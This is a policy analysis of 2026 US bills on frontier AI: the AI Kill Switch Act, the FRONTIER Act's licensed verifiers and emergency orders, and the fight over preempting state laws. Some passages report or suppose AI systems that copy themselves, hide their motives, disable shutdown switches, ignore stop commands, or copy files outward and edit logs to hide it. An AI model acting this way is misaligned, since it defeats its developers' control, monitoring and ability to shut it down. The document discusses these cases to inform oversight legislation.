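Foreign customers have their own reasons to worry about misuse. On July 22, the day before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked diplomats to push back on talk of an American "kill switch" over US technology, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). A law with that name would make the diplomats' job harder. Thierer warned that the bill could put American companies at a disadvantage because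 US law does not govern Chinese systems. But a public law with stated triggers might worry foreign buyers less than a letter that can cut off their access overnight without explanation.

### Services that depend on a model

A shutdown would also affect people who had nothing to do with the incident. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised the question of how businesses would keep operating if the government stopped a model they relied on. In June, companies that had built Fable 5 into their software risked an interruption because of concerns about foreign users. If a hospital used a model to spot dangerous drug combinations, an abrupt shutdown could endanger patients.

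The bill only partly addresses this. CISA must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules on companies' capabilities, but the clause on emergency orders doesn't repeat that instruction. An order must be proportionate to the incident, but the Secretary could meet that test without weighing the harm the shutdown itself would cause.

Supporters can reply that an important service should never depend on a single model, since any model can fail without a government order. This is good advice, but it won't help a hospital that already depends on one. The sponsors could require the Secretary to weigh the effect on essential services before each order, and require companies to keep an earlier version of the model ready. Switching to the earlier version would often work, though it might have the same fault.

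### Copies that nobody can switch off

A company can stop a model on its own computers, but it can't recall weights that others have downloaded. The R Street Institute made a similar point about June, arguing that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints.

The bill is unclear about open models. A company that has to be able to "shut down such technology" might violate the rule by publishing a model's weights, because it could not stop the copies. Or the rule might apply only to the company's own service, in which case the company would comply even if thousands of copies kept running. CISA would have to choose between these readings. The first would in effect ban covered companies from publishing their largest models, and Congress should not leave such an important decision to an unclear phrase. A developer that published weights but ran no service of its own might escape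 the bill altogether.

An AI system could also copy itself without its developer's help. Semafor noted that models have already tried to copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives and disable the switch. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks this worry is premature. He told NBC News that AI systems can't yet "autonomously grab computers" and avoid being shut down, and that the debate shows how "nontechnical" some people are (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). He prefers mandatory monitoring.

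If Gates is right that companies can still shut their systems down, requiring them to keep that ability should be a fairly small burden now, and it would matter more as the systems improved. His case for monitoring is stronger, given how long OpenAI took to notice its own agents in July. The bill counts hiding from a company's monitoring as an incident, which implies that the company has monitoring, but it doesn't list monitoring among the capabilities a company must have.

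### Whether CISA could do the work

CISA would have to define which companies are covered and write the shutdown rules within three months, then revise both every year. It would also investigate incidents, advise on emergency orders and inspect companies for compliance. The bill provides no new money for this work. CISA's staff know a lot about cyberattacks, but judging whether a model concealed an "intention" requires different expertise. The Commerce Department's AI testers are more likely to have it. The bill gives them no role, although the Secretary would have to consult the head of the Commerce Department.

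A weak agency might miss a real emergency, or it might order a full shutdown because it could not tell whether a smaller step would be enough. An overloaded agency would also have little reason to answer a company's petition, since its order would stay in place if it did not respond.

The sponsors could reply that companies would take most of the urgent action. An engineer who sees an agent attacking a bank can stop it in minutes, without waiting for the federal government. This is also the best answer to Thierer's doubt that officials could act fast enough, and it suggests that the capabilities the bill would require are more valuable than the emergency power. An agency would still have to write and enforce the rules for those capabilities, but it wouldn't have to make a perfect decision during a crisis.

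### Lieu's lame-duck push

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before January 3. "This is a common sense idea that should be put into law," he told Bloomberg Government on November 9. He said the lame-duck session was long enough to pass it.

He will probably have to reintroduce the bill. Crowell & Moring expected that any action on AI in the lame-duck session might concern chip exports, and on December 4 AP found no clear consensus on which of the main AI safety ideas could be included in a final law. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, told Giella in November that he hoped Democrats would take up the bill in the next Congress.

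Lieu will then be in a better position to push for it. On November 18 House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, so from January he will help set the House majority's agenda. Trump said in April that there should be a kill switch, but before the midterms he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost Congress.

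## The FRONTIER Act and outside checks on developers

On July 23, 2026, the day Lieu and Moran introduced their kill switch bill, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (FRONTIER Act). It would have outsiders examine the largest AI companies throughout the year, so they might find a problem before anyone needed the kill switch. Two Republicans (Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin) and two Democrats (Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam) joined them, giving the bill three sponsors from each party, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Obernolte's office, 2026).

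Under the FRONTIER Act, private bodies called independent verification organizations, or verifiers, would judge whether a developer's precautions against catastrophe are good enough. The Commerce Department would license them. The bill would also displace some state AI laws.

### Who owes what

The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, the same threshold as in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training such a model, and its further duties depend on its revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. Its affiliates' revenue and spending count too, so Google DeepMind's figures would be combined with its parent company's.

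| | Any frontier developer | Large | Very large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue over 36 months | No minimum | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| AI spending over 36 months | No minimum | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Transparency report for each new or substantially modified model | By the day of release | Same | Same |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 72 hours | Same | Same |
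| Published safety framework | No | Yes, with a yearly review | Same |
| Summary of risks from internal use | No | Usually every three months | Same |
| Outside audit of compliance with the framework | No | Yearly | Same |
| Assessment by a licensed verifier | No | No | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |

The safety framework is the company's public plan for avoiding catastrophe. It must explain how the company decides that a model's abilities are dangerous, how it protects the model's weights and how it decides whether to release a model. The company chooses its own danger thresholds, but failing to follow its published plan would be a federal violation.

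The two audits in the table differ in scope. In the yearly compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the company followed its plan and doesn't need a license. The licensed verifier also judges whether the plan is adequate. A company with a weak plan could therefore pass the compliance audit and fail the verifier's.

A company must exceed both the revenue and the spending thresholds to reach a higher tier. A lab that spent $20 billion over three years trying to build superintelligence, but sold almost nothing, would stay in the lowest tier. It would not have to adopt a framework, undergo an audit or report regularly on internal use, even though outsiders would know very little about its models. Franklin said tying coverage to research spending would spare smaller innovators, but a spending test alone would do that, since few startups spend $1 billion on AI.

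*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the official in charge could raise the thresholds but not lower them. But the bill also directs that official to consider advances in the efficiency of algorithms, which are a reason to lower the computing threshold.

### What counts as a catastrophe

A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

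- gives help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight; or
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The single-incident rule leaves out a model that helps a thousand criminals steal $2 million each, even though the total damage would be $2 billion. Ordinary criminal law would still apply to the thieves. The rule keeps verifiers focused on disasters, but it also means the bill gives developers little reason to look for harm that builds up gradually.

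### A year at a very large developer

Suppose the licensing rules are in force and a very large developer has hired a verifier. In January the company has a safety framework on its website and has registered with the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, the official who would run most of the program. By the day it releases a new model in March, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions, along with the results of its tests for catastrophic risk. It may black out trade secrets, but the Under Secretary gets the full version.

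The verifier can ask for unredacted records and access to staff and systems at any time. In June it finds that the company's monitoring software misses agents that use a particular internal tool. It sends its report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company cannot soften the findings before the government reads them.

The company has 14 days to tell the verifier what it has done or intends to do. The verifier then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the company must send the Under Secretary the main findings and the verifier's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report.

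The bill doesn't clearly require the company to fix the problem. A company that answered that it intended to do nothing would get a bad opinion from the verifier but would seem to have met the deadline. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might add such a requirement, but that phrase appears in a list of rules about licensing verifiers and may apply only to verifiers.

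Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the verification model and supports the bill, asked for more tools to make companies close such gaps early. The simplest would be to let the Under Secretary order a company to fix a specific gap by a set date.

In September the company gives its model a new ability. The verifier decides that the precautions it approved in June are no longer adequate. It must report this within seven days. If the verifier also decides that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can issue an emergency order.

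### The emergency order

An order could suspend or restrict a model's release, internal use or development, and it could apply only to certain users or purposes. It would normally extend to later versions and to new models trained largely on the original's outputs, so a company usually could not avoid it by retraining the model under a new name.

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The company would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explained in writing why there was no time. It could request a hearing within 10 days of receiving the order, and the Secretary would then have to share the evidence and show that it was adequate. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding.

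These limits are better than those in the AI Kill Switch Act, under which an order has no expiry date and the company has no right to written reasons. But the FRONTIER Act gives courts less power at the start. Apart from constitutional claims, a company could not challenge a provisional order in court unless a final order followed. The Secretary could keep a model offline for up to 45 days and then let the order lapse without a judge deciding whether it was justified.

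The bill also leaves unclear how close a disaster must be before the Secretary can act. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, that definition would let the Secretary act whenever a catastrophic risk existed, even if the disaster itself might be years away. Fathom reads the power more narrowly, as available only when a catastrophe is imminent. The word "emergency" favors Fathom's reading, but companies and officials shouldn't have to settle the question during a crisis.

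Another clause would make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. It addresses improvised actions like the one Commerce took against Anthropic in June. It would not prevent every such action, because officials could give another reason, such as keeping technology from foreign nationals. A court would then have to decide whether fear of catastrophe was a substantial part of their real reason.

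### Models used only inside the company

The bill covers internal models much more fully than the Hawley–Blumenthal and Lieu–Moran bills do. A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether to use a model internally, and its regular summaries to the Under Secretary must cover the catastrophic risks of internal use. A very large developer's verifier must also assess internal use. An emergency order could stop a training run before the company had a product to sell.

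Every frontier developer would also have to report critical safety incidents, including those involving internal models, within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

One kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Suppose an internal coding agent copies files to an outside server and then edits its activity log to hide the transfer. The developer would have to report this if the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless it happened in a test designed to provoke deception.

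That exception is narrower than the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, which excludes all structured testing. If the agent edited its log during a routine test of its coding skills, the FRONTIER Act's exception would not apply, because nobody designed that test to provoke deception. This seems the right place to draw the line, because researchers can deliberately provoke bad behavior without having to report it, but they still have to report serious deception that surprises them.

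The bill also requires companies to report theft of a model's weights, actual catastrophic harm and "loss of control". It does not define loss of control, so one company might report an agent that ignored a stop command while another might wait until an agent had left the company's servers. Obernolte and Trahan could borrow the reasonably precise definition in the AI Kill Switch Act.

All of these reports depend on a developer noticing what its models are doing. A verifier would be especially useful because it would examine the developer's monitoring before anything went wrong.

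### Penalties and state attorneys general

A developer that broke the reporting or verification rules could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day. A large developer that failed to register would owe $10,000 a day. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

A company that barely qualified as very large would average about $4.6 million in revenue a day, so a $1 million fine would equal about a fifth of one day's revenue. The same fine would matter little to a company with 20 times the revenue. The prison term would probably worry that company's executives more, but it applies only to emergency orders.

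State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and the verifiers' reports. They could then sue for the ordinary fines or for a court order making the company comply, but they could not enforce an emergency order.

This would matter most if the Justice Department were reluctant to sue a company close to the White House. But a federal lawsuit would prevent or pause a state's lawsuit over the same violation, so a friendly Justice Department could file its own case and settle it cheaply, which might end the state's case too. Congress could reduce this risk by giving the states a say in any settlement.

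The list of fines also seems to contain a drafting error. It includes a penalty for developers who violate subsection (k), but that subsection lets state attorneys general opt in and requires nothing of developers. The list omits the next subsection, which requires companies to keep their assessment records for five years. The drafters probably meant to include it.

### Licensing the verifiers

An organization that wanted a license would have to give the Under Secretary a plan describing its tests, methods and staff qualifications, and how it would check that companies had corrected their failings. The Under Secretary could approve the application only after finding that every part of the plan was adequate and that the applicant was independent of the AI industry. Expert panels could advise on these decisions.

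Different verifiers could use different methods. This flexibility is valuable because a fixed test in a statute could be out of date within a year. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from Lori Trahan's office, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation argued that it would let oversight change as fast as the technology. His support is notable because the same think tank had called Senator Blackburn's much broader AI draft a disaster.

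But it would be very hard for any of the verifiers to judge whether a company's precautions were enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model had a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a disaster that killed 1,000 people. That averages out to ten deaths a year, and the model could still pass if it sped up medical research enough to save more people than that, though many people would refuse that trade.

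Nobody can very confidently estimate the chance of such a disaster or the number of lives saved, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The company would have a reason to hire the more optimistic one. A maximum acceptable risk set by Congress or the Under Secretary would make this less likely.

Another problem is that very large developers would not need a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to take a client. If Congress passed the bill on July 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due at the end of that December. If the first license followed in April 2028, companies would have until April 2029 to hire a verifier. The requirement would never begin if the Under Secretary never issued a license.

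### Who pays

The developer would choose its verifier and presumably pay it. The bill forbids paying the yearly compliance auditor based on the audit's results, and bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other. It sets no such explicit rules for verifiers, but leaves the Under Secretary to write rules on their conflicts of interest and sources of funding.

Those rules would have to deal with a very small market. Only a handful of companies are likely to qualify as very large, so a verifier that lost one client might lose a third of its income. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate mortgage securities and could switch agencies, and the agencies gave high ratings to many securities that later failed.

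The bill gives verifiers a reason to report problems. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's license if models it approved turn out to have inadequate protections, but the verifier can keep its license if it reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. The Under Secretary could also order an additional assessment to check a verifier's findings.

This safeguard would help, but it might not be strong enough. Because disasters are rare and contracts come up for renewal regularly, a lenient verifier might collect fees for many years before anyone discovered its mistakes. The additional assessments would have to be frequent to catch those mistakes sooner.

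Verifiers would also be almost immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only for death or serious physical injury, not for property damage, and would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The bill forbids verifiers from knowingly misleading the government, but its fines apply to developers, so the main penalty for a verifier would be losing its license.

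Some protection makes sense, because few organizations would examine frontier models if one disaster could bankrupt them. But the bill would also protect a verifier that was grossly careless. Fathom describes verifiers as accountable for real-world outcomes, which overstates the consequences they would face.

A better arrangement would have the Under Secretary assign the verifiers and pay them from fees charged to developers. Verifiers would then have no reason to please the companies they examined. The bill doesn't provide for this, though it would require the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency, to report every year on whether the verifiers were independent.

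### Trade secrets

Large developers generally say they support outside audits, but they have reason to object to how much a verifier could see. Training methods are among their most valuable secrets, and a verifier might work for two competitors at once or lose an employee to a rival. A detailed description of a model's safeguards could also help someone defeat them.

The bill would let a company impose security and confidentiality rules on its verifier, as long as they were reasonable and narrowly tailored to protecting its secrets. Reports held by the government would be exempt from public records requests. In the yearly compliance audit, a company could also limit note-taking or require auditors to read documents on its premises.

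Supporters of auditing argue that outsiders need this access to learn anything useful. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment said in Trahan's collection that third-party evaluation would provide "actual insight into labs-as-entities and their internal deployments". The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute also praised the bill but wanted some of the auditing provisions clarified.

The objection justifies strict confidentiality but is a weak reason to reject verification. Accountants and drug inspectors routinely see companies' secrets. A verifier would also have to describe any important limits on its access in its report, so a company that hid too much would have to explain this to the government. The Under Secretary could reduce the remaining risk by requiring a waiting period before a verifier's employees could work for a company they had assessed.

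### An office without a budget

The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the main rules, and would then have to license the verifiers and review every developer's incident reports. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* found that a single line in the bill's definitions creates this position. The bill authorizes no money for the office and gives it no special power to hire technical experts. The office could collect fees only to cover the cost of registering developers.

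The Secretary of Commerce alone would appoint the Under Secretary, whereas the president nominates the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. This could speed up the appointment, but senators wouldn't get to question the person who would oversee the country's most powerful AI companies.

The July bill doesn't mention the obvious alternative, CAISI, the Commerce Department center that already tests frontier models. But CAISI's budget is only about $10 million, and the LessWrong post cited the recent departures of Chris Fall and Paul Christiano as signs of a weak institution. The post also expressed doubt that starting another office would be an improvement.

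A separate bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), would give the center a firmer legal basis. A June draft from the House Science Committee (2026) would have written it into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The committee's substitute text, dated June 22, would require Commerce to appoint a qualified director within three months. Saxena reported that the Science Committee approved the AI bills assigned to it over the summer and that none had reached the House floor by September 17. H.R. 9363 was probably among the bills approved.

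If both bills passed, Commerce would have an AI center and a licensing office that report to different under secretaries. The center's staff have tested frontier models themselves, so they could help judge the verifiers' methods. But the FRONTIER Act doesn't require the two offices to cooperate, and they would compete for the same few experts.

### From the June draft to the July bill

Obernolte and Trahan had first proposed to give the work to CAISI. On June 4 they released a 269-page House discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), whose first title dealt with frontier AI. It would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 through 2029 and let it pay experts more than the usual government salaries. The draft already included independent verification organizations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office.

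The draft's main duties applied to frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). Two technology trade groups supported it, but Ted Lieu and his fellow co-chairs of a House commission on AI said it could not "serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

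The authors then split the draft into separate bills, because a single bill might have gone to as many as eight House committees. Seven weeks later, the FRONTIER Act took up the parts on oversight of developers. It sorts companies into three tiers and has a narrower effect on state law, but it leaves out the draft's funding and hiring powers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, noted that it also leaves out the draft's whistleblower protections.

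The changes won over several critics. Nathan Calvin of Encode called the new text "meaningfully better", though he said important issues remained. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", but wanted some flaws fixed. Trahan's office chose these quotations, so they are not a fair sample of opinion. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* was less favorable, mainly because of the bill's effect on state law and its lack of whistleblower provisions.

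### Trahan's revision

In November Trahan began reworking the bill. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, reported that her new version would expand incident reporting and leave stricter state laws in place. Companies would also have to disclose recursive self-improvement and submit it to audits. Recursive self-improvement means using AI systems to build their own successors largely without people.

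The July text would let a verifier examine AI agents that do research inside a very large developer, but it doesn't specifically require the company to disclose how much of its research the agents do. If agents wrote most of the code for the next model and chose its training data, they could pass on a fault that no employee had noticed. A verifier would want to know which decisions people still made and whether those people understood the work they were approving.

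Disclosure alone would not slow this process. The draft SAFE AI Act would go further and let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. In early December, Hashim and colleagues judged Trahan's revised bill the least prescriptive of the three main frontier AI proposals because it has no binding federal safety standards. That might make it easier to pass. But if a verifier reported that people had almost stopped supervising a company's AI research, the government might have no power to intervene until the risk was imminent.

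As of December 4, Obernolte had not formally signed on to the revised bill, though Trahan said she was still talking to him. His office emphasized a uniform national standard in its July announcement, so the change on state law is probably a bigger obstacle for him than the new audits.

In September he had hoped for a November hearing on the original bill and a December floor vote on a combined package. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill that month as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan will be in the majority when the new Congress begins in January. She may be able to advance her version then, but without the Republican who helped write the original.

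## The dispute over state AI laws

The disagreement between Obernolte and Trahan is probably about preemption, which means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. A federal law can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which forbids stricter state rules. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so states can require employers to pay more.

Congress has passed no safety rules for frontier models, but states have. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish safety plans, and Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in May 2026. Only Illinois requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Many developers want one national standard instead of a growing number of state ones. Preemption, or overriding state laws, is therefore the most valuable thing Congress can offer them in return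 for accepting federal duties, and each attempt at a bipartisan deal has raised the question of how much state law to override.

### From the moratorium to the executive order

In 2025 Republicans tried to block state AI laws for ten years without offering federal rules in return. They put the moratorium into a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. On July 1, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Supporters of preemption clearly needed to offer more in return, although a lopsided vote can exaggerate opposition because senators gain little by defending a provision that is sure to lose.

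Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, and ordering the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to ban state AI regulation. Lieu's office said the next day that only Congress could create a national framework that preempts state laws.

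The administration can still make it harder for a state to keep an AI law. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits that the Justice Department and xAI had brought against it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado may have had reasons other than the lawsuits for the change. EPIC complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation overrides laws like Colorado's when the two conflict. EPIC said the commission had no power to preempt such laws.

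### The White House and Utah's HB 286

The administration also opposed HB 286, a bill in Republican-led Utah written by Republican Representative Doug Fiefia, a former sales manager at Google. The bill covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Those earning at least $500 million a year would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. They would also have needed a child-protection plan if minors were likely to use one of their popular chatbots.

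On February 12, 2026, a White House office told the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered the bill "unfixable". The bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June, the bill's sponsor, Fiefia, beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote. Many issues affect a state primary, but defying the White House on AI evidently did not keep Utah Republicans from nominating him.

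Five weeks after the letter, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the White House wanted to stop states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", but to let them enforce general child-protection laws. HB 286 regulated developers directly, so it was the kind of state law the White House wanted to stop.

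Senator Blackburn's draft that month made a similar distinction. According to Mondaq's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, the draft would preempt state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but not generally applicable laws that happen to affect AI.

### The three-year freeze

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) recounts that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to work with on a preemption bill. Trahan agreed to try, and their June draft of the Great American AI Act combined federal safety rules with a freeze on state ones. The draft would bar states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. States could still regulate how people use AI.

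Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office defended the draft in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), writing that the draft would turn leading state rules on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers into national standards. Large developers would report safety incidents to both state and federal regulators.

It was unclear which state laws the freeze would cover. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that laws such as SB 315 would survive, while DLA Piper thought the freeze could preempt all three frontier laws. DLA Piper's reading is more convincing, because a rule about how a company assesses a model before release is hard to describe as anything but regulation of development.

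Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group ran ads against it in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, according to Roll Call. Bullock thought the draft's federal safety framework was the best proposed so far, but that the preemption clause would make the draft harmful on balance.

A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states asked Congress on June 16 to remove the freeze. The signers were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". Their concern was reasonable, because a privacy law that limits what data a chatbot may learn from also affects how its developer trains it. Michael Moore, a Massachusetts state senator, feared his state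 could lose data privacy protections this way.

The signers were a small, self-selected group among the country's more than 7,000 state legislators. But the nearly even split suggests that the disagreement over preemption is at least as much between Congress and state legislatures as between the parties.

### What section 9(b) would do to an Illinois audit

In July Obernolte and Trahan replaced the freeze with section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act, which would forbid states to "adopt or enforce" rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and incident reporting. This is narrower than the June freeze, but it has no end date. At a panel in Washington on December 1, Fiefia objected to a three-year ban because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption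 as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The three-year limit comes from the June draft, although Keith attributed it to the FRONTIER Act.

Suppose Congress enacted the July bill on July 1, 2027, and Illinois then sued a developer for skipping an audit that SB 315 required that autumn. The developer would argue that section 9(b) had displaced the requirement. Illinois could reply that the audit was not a "new" obligation because the state created it before the federal law existed. The bill does not define "new", so this argument is plausible.

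The company would probably win. The bill stops states from enforcing rules as well as adopting them, and "new" could mean any duty beyond the federal ones. Lori Trahan's office also wrote in its July summary that the clause was aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The summary shows what the drafters intended, though a judge might give it little weight because it came from one member's office.

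If the company won, it could go without an outside audit for about a year, because the federal requirement to hire an auditor would not begin until July 1, 2028. Its federal safety plan would be due the same day, so the auditor might have little to check at first.

The safety plans that California and New York require would have the same problem, because neither state could make a company keep its plan online after July 1, 2027, and federal law would not require a plan for another year. There might also be nowhere to send incident reports for up to 180 days, the time the Commerce Department would have to set up a system to receive them.

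In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready. Congress could easily do this by having each state duty lapse on the day the matching federal duty begins.

Some of the gaps would be permanent. Developers in the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier would owe no federal safety plan or audit, and section 9(b) would stop states from requiring either. The clause on incident reports is broader because it covers safety incidents involving any AI model, while the federal duty to report covers only frontier developers. A state could not, for example, require the makers of small biology models to report dangerous failures. Obernolte and Trahan could fix this by overriding a state duty only for companies that owe a similar federal one.

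The bill would still let states regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors, set rules for their own agencies and apply general laws that don't target AI developers. If Utah passed HB 286 again, section 9(b) would block its safety plan and incident reports but not its child-protection plan. The Utah bill's right for whistleblowers to sue would probably survive too, since it falls outside the three areas.

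### The case for one rulebook

Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argues that companies need a consistent standard in all 50 states. He says that differing rules are especially expensive for small businesses, some of which may leave states where compliance is too hard. Congressman Jay Obernolte's office likewise said that the FRONTIER Act would prevent "a patchwork of state regulations".

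CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, so the result depends mostly on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate is also of little use for judging section 9(b), because Trahan's office named three laws as the clause's targets, while CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 alone.

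Schruers's example of conflicting rules has a similar weakness. He cited online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information needed to do so. That is a real problem, but section 9 explicitly lets states keep their age-verification rules. The cost to small businesses is also a weak reason to override frontier AI laws, which mostly apply to very large companies.

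A better argument for a national rule is that a developer usually trains one model for the whole country. If California required the developer to train that model differently, Texans would get the changed model too, although they can't vote in California. Fiefia partly agrees. He told the December panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states handle matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Section 9 divides responsibilities in roughly the same way.

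State lawmakers can reply that Congress has had years to write such a rule and has not done so. They have also tried to keep their laws similar. Fiefia and a Vermont Democrat lead a national task force on state AI policy, and HB 286 used the same computing threshold as the FRONTIER Act. If a federal rule set a ceiling and proved too weak, only Congress could correct it, and Congress has so far been much slower than the states.

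### Trahan's floor

On November 19 Trahan released a section-by-section summary of a revised bill that includes what she calls "floor preemption". The bill would override state laws that protect people less than it does and leave more protective ones in place. She had not released the bill's text as of November 29.

Under this version, Illinois could keep enforcing its audit requirement if it was stricter than the federal one. But safety laws are harder to compare than minimum wages, because a law can be stricter in one way and weaker in another. For example, HB 286 would have given companies 15 days to report an incident, which is weaker than the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline. If a state kept the 15-day deadline but required reports of many more kinds of incident, it would be unclear which law was stricter overall.

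Trahan will need to specify whether courts should compare whole laws or individual duties, and who decides when they conflict. Comparing individual duties seems better, because otherwise a state could lose a valuable audit rule just because its reporting deadline is slow. The Under Secretary could also publish a list of the state duties that survive, so that companies would not have to sue to find out.

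Lieu is drafting his own testing, auditing and disclosure bill, which would also set federal minimum standards that states could exceed. In December 2025 he had accepted that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress set a "reasonable standard". By November 9, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast, he said he would reject a bill that barred states from exceeding federal standards. He still asked companies whether they would rather have one federal regulator or 50 state ones, although federal minimums would leave them with a federal regulator and some state ones.

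### What a floor gives up

A federal floor would override only weaker state rules, so industry would not get most of what it wanted from preemption. A company that meets the federal rule usually meets those weaker rules already, so removing them mainly saves it some paperwork. The state rules that could make it change how it trains or releases a model are the stricter ones, and those would remain.

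Industry support already seemed to shrink as the preemption clause narrowed. Two technology trade groups backed the June draft with its broad freeze, but CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the July bill. The evidence is weak, since a group can support a bill without appearing in a press release.

Developers might still accept a federal floor if Trahan's revision keeps the July bill's limits on improvised federal orders like the one Anthropic received in June. A large developer may care more about those limits than about avoiding an Illinois audit.

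Obernolte will be harder to persuade, because a national standard has been his goal from the start. The White House wants one too, and Trump has little reason to sign a bill that leaves the strictest state laws in place. But Moran and Hawley have argued for their bills on safety grounds, and the 98 Republicans who signed the June letter wanted Congress to leave state laws alone. A federal floor would probably lose the support of the Republicans who most wanted preemption, though a few who worry mainly about safety might still back it.

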